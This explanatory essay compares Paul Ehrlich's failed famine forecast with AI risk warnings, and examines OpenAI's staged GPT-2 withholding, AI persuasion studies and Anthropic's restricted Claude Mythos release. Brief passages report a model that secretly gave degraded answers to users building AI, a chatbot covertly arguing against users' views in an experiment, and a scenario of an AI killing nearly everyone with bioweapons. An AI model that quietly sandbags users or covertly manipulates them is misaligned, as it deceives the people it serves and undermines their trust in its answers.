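# How AI risk forecasters and population alarmists responded when their predictions were not met

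## The failed famine forecast and why AI warnings are compared with it

In their 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, the Stanford University biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife, Anne Ehrlich, argued that the human population, then about 3.5 billion, was growing faster than food production and that mass starvation would follow within a few years. The book became a bestseller and made Paul Ehrlich a celebrity. Far fewer people starved than the Ehrlichs predicted, but they defended the book for decades.

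Critics of people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) now treat the Ehrlichs as a precedent. They claim that the AI warnings will fail as the famine forecast did, and that forecasters will explain away each missed expectation with the same excuses. Nobody yet knows how AI will turn out, but readers can check the claim about excuses because AI forecasters have already offered some of them in public, dated texts. The usual excuses are that the forecast was only a scenario, that it was early, that the warning worked, and that the conditions for harm remain. The Ehrlichs pointed to a disclaimer about scenarios, blamed the timing, and credited the book with helping to lower birth rates.

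### What the Ehrlichs forecast and what happened

The prologue to the Ehrlichs' 1968 text, reprinted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), opens by declaring the battle to feed humanity over. The Ehrlichs wrote that famines would strike in the 1970s and that "hundreds of millions" would die of hunger, whatever emergency programmes anyone began. They added that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. The forecast therefore specifies an event, a decade and an approximate death toll.

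The forecast's wording varies a little. The presenter of *Paul Ehrlich* (2026), an episode of the BBC radio statistics programme More or Less, read a version that covers the 1970s and 1980s. Ehrlich went further elsewhere than he did in the book. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), the science writer Matt Ridley quotes a 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death within the coming decade.

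The World Peace Foundation, a research organisation at Tufts University, keeps the best record of what followed, a catalogue of every famine since 1870 estimated to have killed at least 100,000 people. Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) charts this catalogue, dividing the deaths in most famines evenly among the years they lasted. In the table below, the figures for the 1960s and 2010s are Ridley's, taken from Our World in Data. The other figures are sums of the entries in the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024), with the deaths in long famines divided evenly by year.

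| Decade | Deaths in large famines | Deadliest episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 29.7 million | China (Great Leap Forward) |
| 1970s | about 4.2 million | Bangladesh, Cambodia, Biafra |
| 1980s | about 1.6 million | Ethiopia, Mozambique |
| 1990s | about 1.0 million | North Korea, Somalia |
| 2000s | about 0.5 million | eastern Congo, Darfur |
| 2010s | 1.1 million | northern Nigeria, Somalia |

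"Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million deaths. Famines in the 1970s killed about 2 percent of that number. The later wording would also allow deaths from the 1980s to count, but adding them raises the total only to about 3 percent. These numbers are rough, and the catalogue's compilers warn against using it for precise statistics, but no plausible correction would close so large a gap.

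A single famine, which followed from the Chinese government's collectivisation of farming, accounts for nearly all the famine deaths of the 1960s, so it is fairer to compare the 1970s with a longer period. According to Our World in Data (2025), famines commonly killed over 10 million people a decade in the late 1800s and the first half of the 1900s. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* gives about 130 million deaths for 1870 to 1970 and fewer than 9 million for 1970 to 2022. The 1970s, when the Ehrlichs expected the catastrophe, were therefore mild by the standards of the previous hundred years.

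In their 2009 article "The Population Bomb Revisited", the Ehrlichs estimated that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and hunger-related disease since 1968. That figure may well be of the right order of magnitude, but it includes deaths from chronic hunger, which kills people every year without a distinct episode and which the famine catalogue deliberately excludes. It also averages about 75 million deaths per decade, well short of the hundreds of millions forecast for the 1970s alone. Chronic hunger was already killing people on a vast scale before 1968, so its continuation does little to support a forecast of new famines and a rising death rate.

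The death rate is the clearer test, and it fell. Reason puts it at 12 deaths per 1,000 people in 1968 and 8 in 2023. More or Less gives the same final figure but a starting figure of 17. The two starting figures cannot both be right, but both show a decline. Life expectancy is arguably the better measure, because a young population can have a low death rate even when its health is poor. By Reason's figures, life expectancy rose from 57 years to 73.

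The food supply kept up with population largely because of the Green Revolution, the rapid rise in harvests that began in Mexico and spread through Asia in the 1960s. Norman Borlaug, an American agronomist, bred high-yielding wheat that Mexico, India and Pakistan adopted, and other breeders developed high-yielding rice. Farmers combined the new seeds with artificial fertiliser, pesticides and better farm management. Peter Alexander, who studies food systems at the University of Edinburgh, told More or Less that cereal yields have risen by about 250 percent since 1961, and that farmers grew 34 percent more cereal per person in 2024 than in 1961, although the population had more than doubled. He also said that intensive farming harms the environment. The Green Revolution was under way before the Ehrlichs published, and global fertility had already begun to decline.

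Better wheat was only one reason the predicted famines did not happen. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) attributes the decline in famine deaths to richer economies, better transport and healthcare, fewer wars and the spread of democracy, as well as to larger harvests. The Ehrlichs were wrong about the size of the disaster and, to a large extent, about its cause, since the famines that did occur in the 1970s fit their account poorly. In Bangladesh in 1974, food prices soared although the amount of food per person had not dropped significantly. On one account, floods led traders and households to expect a shortage, and their buying caused one. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge starved the population through forced collectivisation.

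### Tetlock on how experts protect a failed forecast

People who make a public forecast and see it fail rarely just withdraw it. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, studied how they respond in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), using forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. For part of the study, Tetlock asked experts in advance how probable an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how probable it would be if the main rival view was correct. These answers determine how much experts should change their beliefs once the outcome is known. If an expert said an outcome was four times as probable under the rival view, and it then happened, the expert should multiply the odds of the rival view by four. Tetlock found that experts whose expectations had failed changed their beliefs much less than their own estimates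 implied they should.

Forecasters explained their failed predictions with a small set of arguments that Tetlock named "belief system defenses". They said that the conditions for the forecast were never met, that an outside shock intervened, that the predicted outcome almost happened, or that it would still happen later. They also argued that politics is too unpredictable for one miss to mean much, that overestimating the danger was the right mistake to make, or that an improbable outcome had simply occurred.

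The defenses used by the Ehrlichs and by AI forecasters overlap with those on Tetlock's list. "It was early" is on the list almost word for word, and "the condition still holds" is close to the complaint that the conditions were never met. "The warning worked" resembles the defense that an outside shock intervened, except that the forecaster's own audience causes the shock. "It was a scenario" does not really belong with the rest, because a person who uses it denies having made a forecast.

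None of this shows that a given defence is false. Forecasters sometimes are early, and conditions sometimes do go unmet. But forecasters who were simply wrong will also say they were early, so a listener learns almost nothing from the defence about which kind of forecaster is speaking. The listener has to check other evidence, such as whether the original text stated the condition or whether the delayed event has since come closer. Tetlock became suspicious because, across many experts, those whose forecasts had failed were more willing to argue that history had nearly gone the other way than those whose forecasts had come true, although luck must have helped some of the successful ones.

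### How the comparison with AI arose

"AI risk forecasters" is a loose label that covers independent writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who has warned about AI for over two decades, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. It also covers groups that publish forecasts, such as the AI Futures Project, and the heads of AI companies, some of whom warn that the systems they are building could cause extinction. Their forecasts differ, so one forecaster's missed expectation does not automatically count against the rest. Yudkowsky thinks that human extinction is the most likely result of building an AI smarter than people. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts the whole line of argument, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander's published estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity range from one in five to one in three.

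Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) is an early and full statement of the parallel. Published in the same week as an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* magazine, it opens with Ehrlich's line that the end would come "sometime in the next 15 years" and invites the reader to mistake the line for Yudkowsky's. Pessimists Archive argues that both men are fatalists, too invested in their positions to question them. As examples of what happens when governments listen to such warnings, it cites India's forced sterilisations and China's one-child policy, which followed the population scare, and it notes that Yudkowsky has called for governments to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. The article closes with a question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before a forecaster concedes that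 the reason for expecting the end was wrong.

Anyone who forecasts a catastrophe ought to have an answer to Brand's question. The parallel between Ehrlich's and Yudkowsky's sentences is weaker. The Ehrlichs said that famine would come whatever anyone did, while Yudkowsky, in the sentence quoted, described what would follow from "building a superhumanly smart AI", and none existed in 2023. The article also predicts that Yudkowsky will be proved as wrong as Ehrlich, but gives no date by which this should happen.

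In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, lists Ehrlich's population bomb with peak oil and other feared catastrophes. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and concludes that the only open question is why people keep making such claims. But Lewis lists only alarms he considers failures, so his list can't show how often alarms fail. One entry is also not a clear failure. Lewis contrasts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions with 7 million deaths from Covid-19, yet the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. The warning may have overstated the toll, but a pandemic did arrive within months.

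By late 2024 the idea had spread well beyond Ehrlich's old opponents. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit that December, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper, said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending, and people were starting to discount the warnings.

Ehrlich's death on 13 March 2026, announced in Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), brought his famine forecast back into the news. The pieces by Reason, Ridley and More or Less that spring discussed its failure without mentioning AI. Others soon compared AI warnings with it. In September, Issues & Insights' editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) responded to a post by Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic. It opens with quotations from Coxon, Ehrlich and the climate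 activist Greta Thunberg. The opening quotes Coxon as saying that AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade", but the editorial later quotes his post as saying that the people building AI believe it "could" do so. The editorial thus turns a report of what other people think possible into a flat assertion, and treats it as the same sort of claim as Ehrlich's unqualified forecast.

*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) traces a line from *The Population Bomb* through *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used a computer simulation to project collapse, to present-day forecasts of AI doom. Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on the history of forecasting, argues that in each case someone extends an exponential curve until it ends in disaster, and that the charts give the result an authority it has not earned. Recht also makes an argument that is in tension with this one, that AI forecasts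 are really "design documents" because they describe what AI companies want to build and are receiving trillions of dollars to build. The Ehrlichs' famine forecasts had no such investment behind them. If Recht is right about the money, forecasts of what AI will be able to do have a better chance of coming true than the Ehrlichs' forecasts had, whether or not those abilities lead to doom.

Ehrlich's own record is also still disputed. In November 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to him that put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Jerusalem Demsas (2026) objected in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that the tribute gave one paragraph to his most influential book and left out the coercive policies he had favoured. India's government sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977.

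People who take AI risk seriously reply that critics accuse the field of crying wolf but almost never cite a dated AI catastrophe that someone credible predicted and that then failed to occur. The documents critics usually have in mind give no date for a catastrophe. These are the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many AI scientists and executives signed two months later, and Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, did give a date range in 2023, but it was for AI smarter than people rather than for a catastrophe. His range was 5 to 20 years, so it runs until 2043.

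The reply is largely right about the record up to early 2025, when its defenders set it out most fully, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. An open call on Twitter for counterexamples turned up none that were both specific and clearly false, though mostly sympathetic readers saw it. The word "credible" also excludes activist groups that made wilder claims. Above all, forecasters who avoid dates cannot miss them, and Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give a timeline. Perhaps the closest he has come is a remark, quoted by Pessimists Archive, that a child conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Such a child will reach kindergarten in 2027 or 2028, and "a fair chance" does not specify a probability. Some defenders do answer Brand's question, accepting that the charge of crying wolf will be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity exists by about 2035.

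### Four kinds of statement

Much of this dispute comes from treating different kinds of statement as if they were all forecasts. The important question in each case is which outcomes would be evidence against the forecast, such as a deadline passing without the predicted event.

A dated forecast is a claim that an event will happen, or has a stated probability of happening, by a given time. The 1968 famine forecast was one, and it had failed by the end of the 1970s. A bet is a dated forecast with money staked on it. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more in real terms by 1990, and he lost and had to pay Simon $576.07. A single miss is weaker evidence against a forecaster who gave a probability than against one who said the event would happen. Ehrlich once said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000, and a person who offers even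 odds expects to be wrong half the time. England's survival still counts against him, because almost everyone else would have put the chance of its disappearance close to zero.

A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which its author need not think is the most likely one. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with Alexander as a co-author, includes a scenario in which an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills nearly everyone. A date in a story is not by itself a claim that the event will happen then, so readers have to judge from what the authors wrote around the story whether they also made that claim.

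A conditional warning states that harm will follow if some condition is met. In Yudkowsky's sentence in *Time*, the condition is that somebody builds a superhumanly smart AI, and the harm is that everyone dies. Humanity's survival does not count against the warning as long as nobody has built such a system. Because conditional warnings are hard to refute, critics suspect that forecasters use them to avoid being proved wrong. But a doctor's warning about a drug is also hard to refute when the patient has not taken it.

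A precautionary decision is one made because harm is possible, without claiming that it is likely. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that generates text, and held back the largest version because it feared people would misuse it. That decision may still have been sensible even if no serious misuse follows, just as buying fire insurance can be sensible even if there is no fire. Whether it was depends on what OpenAI knew at the time, how likely and how severe the possible harm was, and what was lost by holding the model back.

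## The decision to withhold GPT-2 and how it was later defended

Enough time has passed to judge OpenAI's decision about GPT-2. The company named the harms it feared, withheld the full model for nine months and published a review of what it had learned. Several people involved have since given conflicting explanations of the decision.

### What OpenAI wrote in February 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. By doing this repeatedly, the program could continue an opening for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, described the output as close to human quality but unreliable. Only about half the samples were reasonable even on subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit. The program also sometimes described fires burning under water.

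OpenAI then listed four malicious uses it could "imagine" for such programs: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). Because of these concerns, it published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to talk.

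OpenAI gave no probability, date or scale for any of these harms, so the announcement was a precautionary decision and not a dated forecast. But Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later recalled in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that he and his colleagues had seen the harms as "imminent and significant". The announcement was more guarded than their beliefs, so anyone who scores only its text will miss an expectation that failed.

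The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. The *Guardian* used it the same day in the headline of Hern's *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release* (2019) and attributed the judgement to the program's creators. The Verge's November headline, *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019), dropped the "may" and presented the judgement as something OpenAI had said. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* put the phrase in quotation marks as OpenAI's own declaration. Issues & Insights similarly made Jacob Coxon's claim more certain than his "could" had made it.

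OpenAI was partly responsible for the coverage. The Next Web reproduced a complaint from the researcher Matt Gardner that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. Packt, a technology publisher, collected reactions that week, including one from Mark Riedl, another AI researcher. He called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, which he said had done good work, had made it look more impressive by withholding it, and could now talk about saving the world. From the start, then, critics charged that the warning was really publicity.

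The online magazine The Gradient published arguments on both sides, first an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and then a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. The reply argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media to learn what was true.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The dates and sizes below come from OpenAI's own review, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

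| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 24% | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | about half | The first version of the review |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | The updated review and a detection program |

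In the review, OpenAI's staff wrote that they "chose a staged release process" and began it in February. But the February announcement did not mention further stages, and OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, in an update to the original post. This matters a little because later defences of the decision rely heavily on the stages, which OpenAI seems to have worked out as it went along.

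In May, OpenAI reasoned that the second model carried a higher risk of misuse than the first but a much lower one than the full model, and that many other groups could already train something similar. OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to the larger versions. A team at Cornell University studied whether readers believed the program's text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use the program. Groups at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin worked on bias and detection.

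By August, some results supported more caution. OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. The company estimated that a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time, while existing detectors were right in the low to mid 90s. It released the third model anyway and planned to release the last within a few months. It made a real commitment by saying in advance what evidence could change that plan, namely a partner's findings or malicious use of the third model.

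### The evidence for releasing the full model

In November OpenAI gave its reasons for releasing the largest version, the first of which concerned credibility. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch used 300 news stories generated by each of the three larger models from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. This time a script removed stray advertisements and nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 online survey workers each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

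The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more readers. OpenAI concluded that the full model added little to what people could already use. That is a fair reading of the results, but a company can nearly always say this truthfully if it releases models in small enough steps. OpenAI had set the baseline itself by releasing the 774-million-parameter model in August, and that earlier release brought the larger increase in credibility, 0.65 points compared with 0.19.

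The averages also don't show how highly readers rated the best stories, which are the ones a propagandist would choose. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the full model's story perfect marks, compared with 14 for the next largest model's. Some readers suspected fake news, and one complained that a story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody indicated that a machine might have written the story they read.

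The second finding concerned a program OpenAI had built to detect text from the full model. It identified such text about 95 percent of the time, which OpenAI acknowledged was too low for the program to be used alone. For example, suppose that one post in a hundred is machine-written and that the detector is wrong 5 percent of the time about both kinds of text. Among 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

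The most worrying result came from the Middlebury researchers, who fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist. They then had each version continue the opening "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The versions quickly began using the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the right ideology, although the white supremacist one at one point produced several lines of attack on Christianity. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector, GROVER, to catch. By November, OpenAI had better evidence than in February that somebody could misuse GPT-2 for propaganda.

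OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and had seen people discuss misusing GPT-2, but the discussion had died down by May, and those who took part seemed to lack the skill to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this method. A government or a sophisticated criminal group would not plan misuse on a public forum, and several governments had already experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring also covered months in which the full model was not generally available, so it could not show directly what people would do with that model.

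At the time of the November release, OpenAI still thought that misuse would become more likely as such programs became more coherent. But it had concluded that less skilled groups posed a less immediate threat than it had thought, and that holding back one more model would no longer achieve much. On this evidence, OpenAI was not admitting that its February concerns had been imaginary.

### The outside replications

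Other researchers strongly influenced that last conclusion. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2 around June 2019. He planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, including some at OpenAI. In his *Addendum*, Leahy admitted that his copy was much weaker than the original. It scored 43.79 to GPT-2's 18.67 on one standard test of text prediction and 109.47 to 8.63 on another, where lower scores are better. He doubted that it was as dangerous as even the smallest model OpenAI had released. He still kept it private, because he thought it might give somebody a shortcut to a more powerful model and because releasing it would undermine his wider message.

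In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a model the size of the full GPT-2 online for anyone to download, more than two months before OpenAI published its own. They had no previous experience of language modelling and trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing that Google provided. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported results similar to OpenAI's on most tests. They argued that if two students could do this, many others could too, and that defenders needed such models to detect text the models produced.

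By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) recorded reactions to that month's staged release, which were largely about how easily the model could be replicated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but saw some value in the precedent. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

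The replications show that withholding GPT-2 could keep others from having such a model for only a few months. OpenAI had already acknowledged in February that others could reproduce it. Clark has since gone further than most of the critics. He suspects that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had published GPT-2, because withholding it gave people a reason to prove the company wrong.

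### How the people involved later explained it

Clark's 2024 retrospective is the fullest of the later accounts. By then he had left OpenAI and co-founded a rival, Anthropic. He wrote that every malicious use on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less effect than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models up to then was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which was not on the list.

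This resembles the defence that Tetlock heard so often, that the predicted outcome would still happen later. It is also an easy defence to make, because the list gives no scale, and a single misleading news article would satisfy the first item. But instead of using the delay to defend his original view, Clark wrote that people in his field have a poor record of predicting when harms will arrive and how severe they will be. He said this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined risks to justify policy. He thought OpenAI had run too few experiments. For example, it had compared artificial news with real news but had not tested anything related to impersonation. He also thought its staff had asked what a malicious version of OpenAI might do, although few malicious groups have anything like its skill and misuse became common only once the programs were easy to use.

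Clark also changed his mind about policy. He had become sceptical of licences for AI developers and of a worldwide pause, partly because he expected governments to keep any powers they acquired. He also noted that training a model like GPT-2 had cost perhaps $100,000 in 2019 and no more than about $500 five years later, and concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so fast. Clark changed his views considerably, whereas most of the experts in Tetlock's study changed theirs less than their own estimates required. Without an estimate from Clark in 2019, however, nobody can tell whether he changed his views by the right amount.

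OpenAI's later findings partly support this. After about two years of giving developers access to its newer models, the company reported that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most".

In March 2025 OpenAI offered a different explanation in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI wrote was its approach to GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and preferred to release systems and learn from how people used them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted what appears to be an earlier wording, in which the caution was "disproportionate"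 to the systems' apparent power. OpenAI did not quite call withholding GPT-2 a mistake in either version, but most readers took it that way.

Miles Brundage helped to plan the GPT-2 release, co-wrote the 2019 review, and later led OpenAI's policy research before leaving the company. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that Brundage replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared what it learned each time, the same approach the company now claimed to have discovered. He wrote that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution, and that "none of it" rested on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly. His larger worry was that if people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, a company can dismiss any concern as alarmist until somebody produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

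The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI justified the decision by listing particular kinds of misuse, and a sudden leap to AGI was not among its reasons. But the company's account is partly right. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that anyone who hoped to build AGI would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. So the staff were practising for AGI, among other things. However, people can sensibly practise for something they expect to arrive gradually, so this does not establish that the staff were wrong about the pace.

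Both sides also have an interest in their version being believed. OpenAI now sells access to its models and benefits if release looks like the safe course, and Brundage was defending his own work.

### Whether the reply could excuse any alarm

Brundage held that GPT-2 deserved caution when OpenAI announced it, whatever happened afterwards. Mowshowitz agreed that the fears "look silly now, but that's hindsight." Critics should judge a decision by what the people making it knew at the time, but this requires checking what they did know. Without that check, the principle would excuse almost anyone, since most people who raise a false alarm can say that the danger looked real at the time.

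For GPT-2 the results of that check are mixed. Anyone at OpenAI could read the program's output, so the concern was not pure speculation. But the company had little evidence that people would use it in the ways it feared, and it knew that others could build their own, so it could hope for only a short delay. Withholding the model also did little harm, since researchers waited nine months for one model and had smaller versions to work with in the meantime. Such a brief, mild precaution seems defensible on thin evidence, but the same evidence would not have justified a permanent refusal to publish or a law against training such models.

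The principle would not justify the famine forecast either. What people knew in 1968 could have supported serious concern about hunger, but not certainty that hundreds of millions would starve.

The defence is still incomplete because nobody at OpenAI published a probability of serious misuse in 2019. Outsiders can't tell whether the staff thought it was likely or a small risk worth guarding against. Clark's word "imminent" suggests that he, at least, thought it was likely. If so, the decision may have been reasonable but based on a wrong belief.

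Mowshowitz's defence also wrongly implies that OpenAI could have shut GPT-2 off after releasing it. He wrote that the point of releasing a system in steps is to find out what happens "while still being able to turn the damn thing off", and that OpenAI did this. But OpenAI put each version of GPT-2 online for anyone to download, so it could not recall a version, only refuse to publish the next one. A decision to withhold a model can be reversed, unlike a decision to publish it, and this is a better argument for the 2019 decision than Mowshowitz's.

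### Whether the feared harm arrived later

Defenders of the decision should not rely on hindsight if its critics are not allowed to. Harm from a far more capable program in 2026 would not show that GPT-2 was dangerous in 2019, though it could show whether OpenAI was worried about the right thing.

AI systems have certainly become persuasive. In an experiment Clark described in *Import AI 414*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, was better than people at steering others towards an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that newer systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money.

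*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to the covert manipulation that worried OpenAI. In an experiment involving 3,160 people, a chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

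These results don't fit the 2019 list well. Three of OpenAI's four items depend on deception, because the reader is not supposed to know that a news story is false, that a correspondent is an impostor or that a post is fake. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, open argument was far more persuasive than the hidden method. But the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, so its users may have met far fewer arguments, and the experiment covered only one policy. A shift of 1 point could also decide a close election if it happened across a whole electorate, though nobody has shown that it would. None of these studies measured spam or phishing, where a criminal needs a victim to click a link, not change a political view.

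By late 2026, AI could do what OpenAI had feared and much more, but the evidence for large effects on public opinion came from people who knew they were hearing an argument. Clark concluded in 2024 that the harms were real but had come later and been less significant than he expected. His conclusion holds up fairly well for covert political persuasion, but it does not extend to persuasion in general.

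### Claude Mythos Preview

For several years few companies copied the staged release. Most instead tested their models, added safeguards and released them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommended staged release, but that it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

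In April 2026 Anthropic again withheld a model from general release. It restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to defensive security work. Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, became partners in the scheme, called Project Glasswing, and more than 40 others received access to check important software. Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who are all named on the GPT-2 announcement, were among Anthropic's co-founders.

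Anthropic's evidence was of a different kind from anything OpenAI had in February 2019. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although an automated testing tool had run the faulty line of code five million times. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model also wrote 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had written two in several hundred attempts.

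Other programmers can check a claim like this by confirming whether the flaws exist in the public software. Several people outside the company had already noticed the trend. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of Linux, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong or poor until about a month earlier, when that suddenly changed. He was describing AI tools in general, not Mythos, so his remark supports Anthropic's account but doesn't confirm it. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create buzz, but that he expected the caution to be justified in this case. Clark had complained in 2024 that OpenAI made strong claims without enough experiments behind them, a mistake Anthropic did not repeat.

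About two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a version of the model to the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the psychologist Gary Marcus took the release as proof that the same people had been repeating a routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He noted that the world had not ended, that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning, and that anyone could now pay to use the supposedly dangerous model.

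The last point leaves out that Anthropic released the model in two versions, as *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains. Claude Mythos 5 went at first only to selected partners. Claude Fable 5, the public version, was the same model with filters added. When a user asked about computer security, biology or chemistry, the system either refused or passed the request to a weaker model. Anthropic warned that the filters were imperfect. It had also said in April that it meant to make models of this class widely available once it had developed safeguards, so the public release followed its original plan.

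The fact that the world had not ended is also poor evidence against Anthropic's warning, which was the much narrower claim that attackers could use the model to break into software. In the two months Marcus was counting, attackers had no general access to the model, and Anthropic's partners were using it to find flaws and get them fixed.

Marcus's argument about incentives is stronger. Warning that a product is extraordinarily powerful also advertises it, and Anthropic benefited. But a company would get the same publicity whether or not the danger was real, so the benefit is little evidence either way. Fable 5 itself offers a better example for his case. At first, the public version gave worse answers to people trying to build advanced AI, without telling them. Developers were furious, and Anthropic began notifying users when the system refused or switched to the weaker model. Anthropic kept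 the restriction, along with another on distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. These restrictions may make misuse harder, but they also hinder Anthropic's competitors, which gives outsiders more reason to doubt them as precautions.

### The contrast with the famine forecast

Both AI companies allowed for the possibility that they were wrong. OpenAI wrote that it was unsure, gave itself six months to reconsider, published its findings and then released the model. Anthropic described in advance the safeguards that would allow a wider release. The Ehrlichs had said mass starvation was certain and set no date for reconsidering.

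The consequences of acting on a mistaken warning also differed. A company can later release a model it withheld, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 after nine months, but India's government could not undo the harm it did to the people it sterilised in 1976 and 1977.

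## AI 2027 and the defence that a scenario is not a prediction

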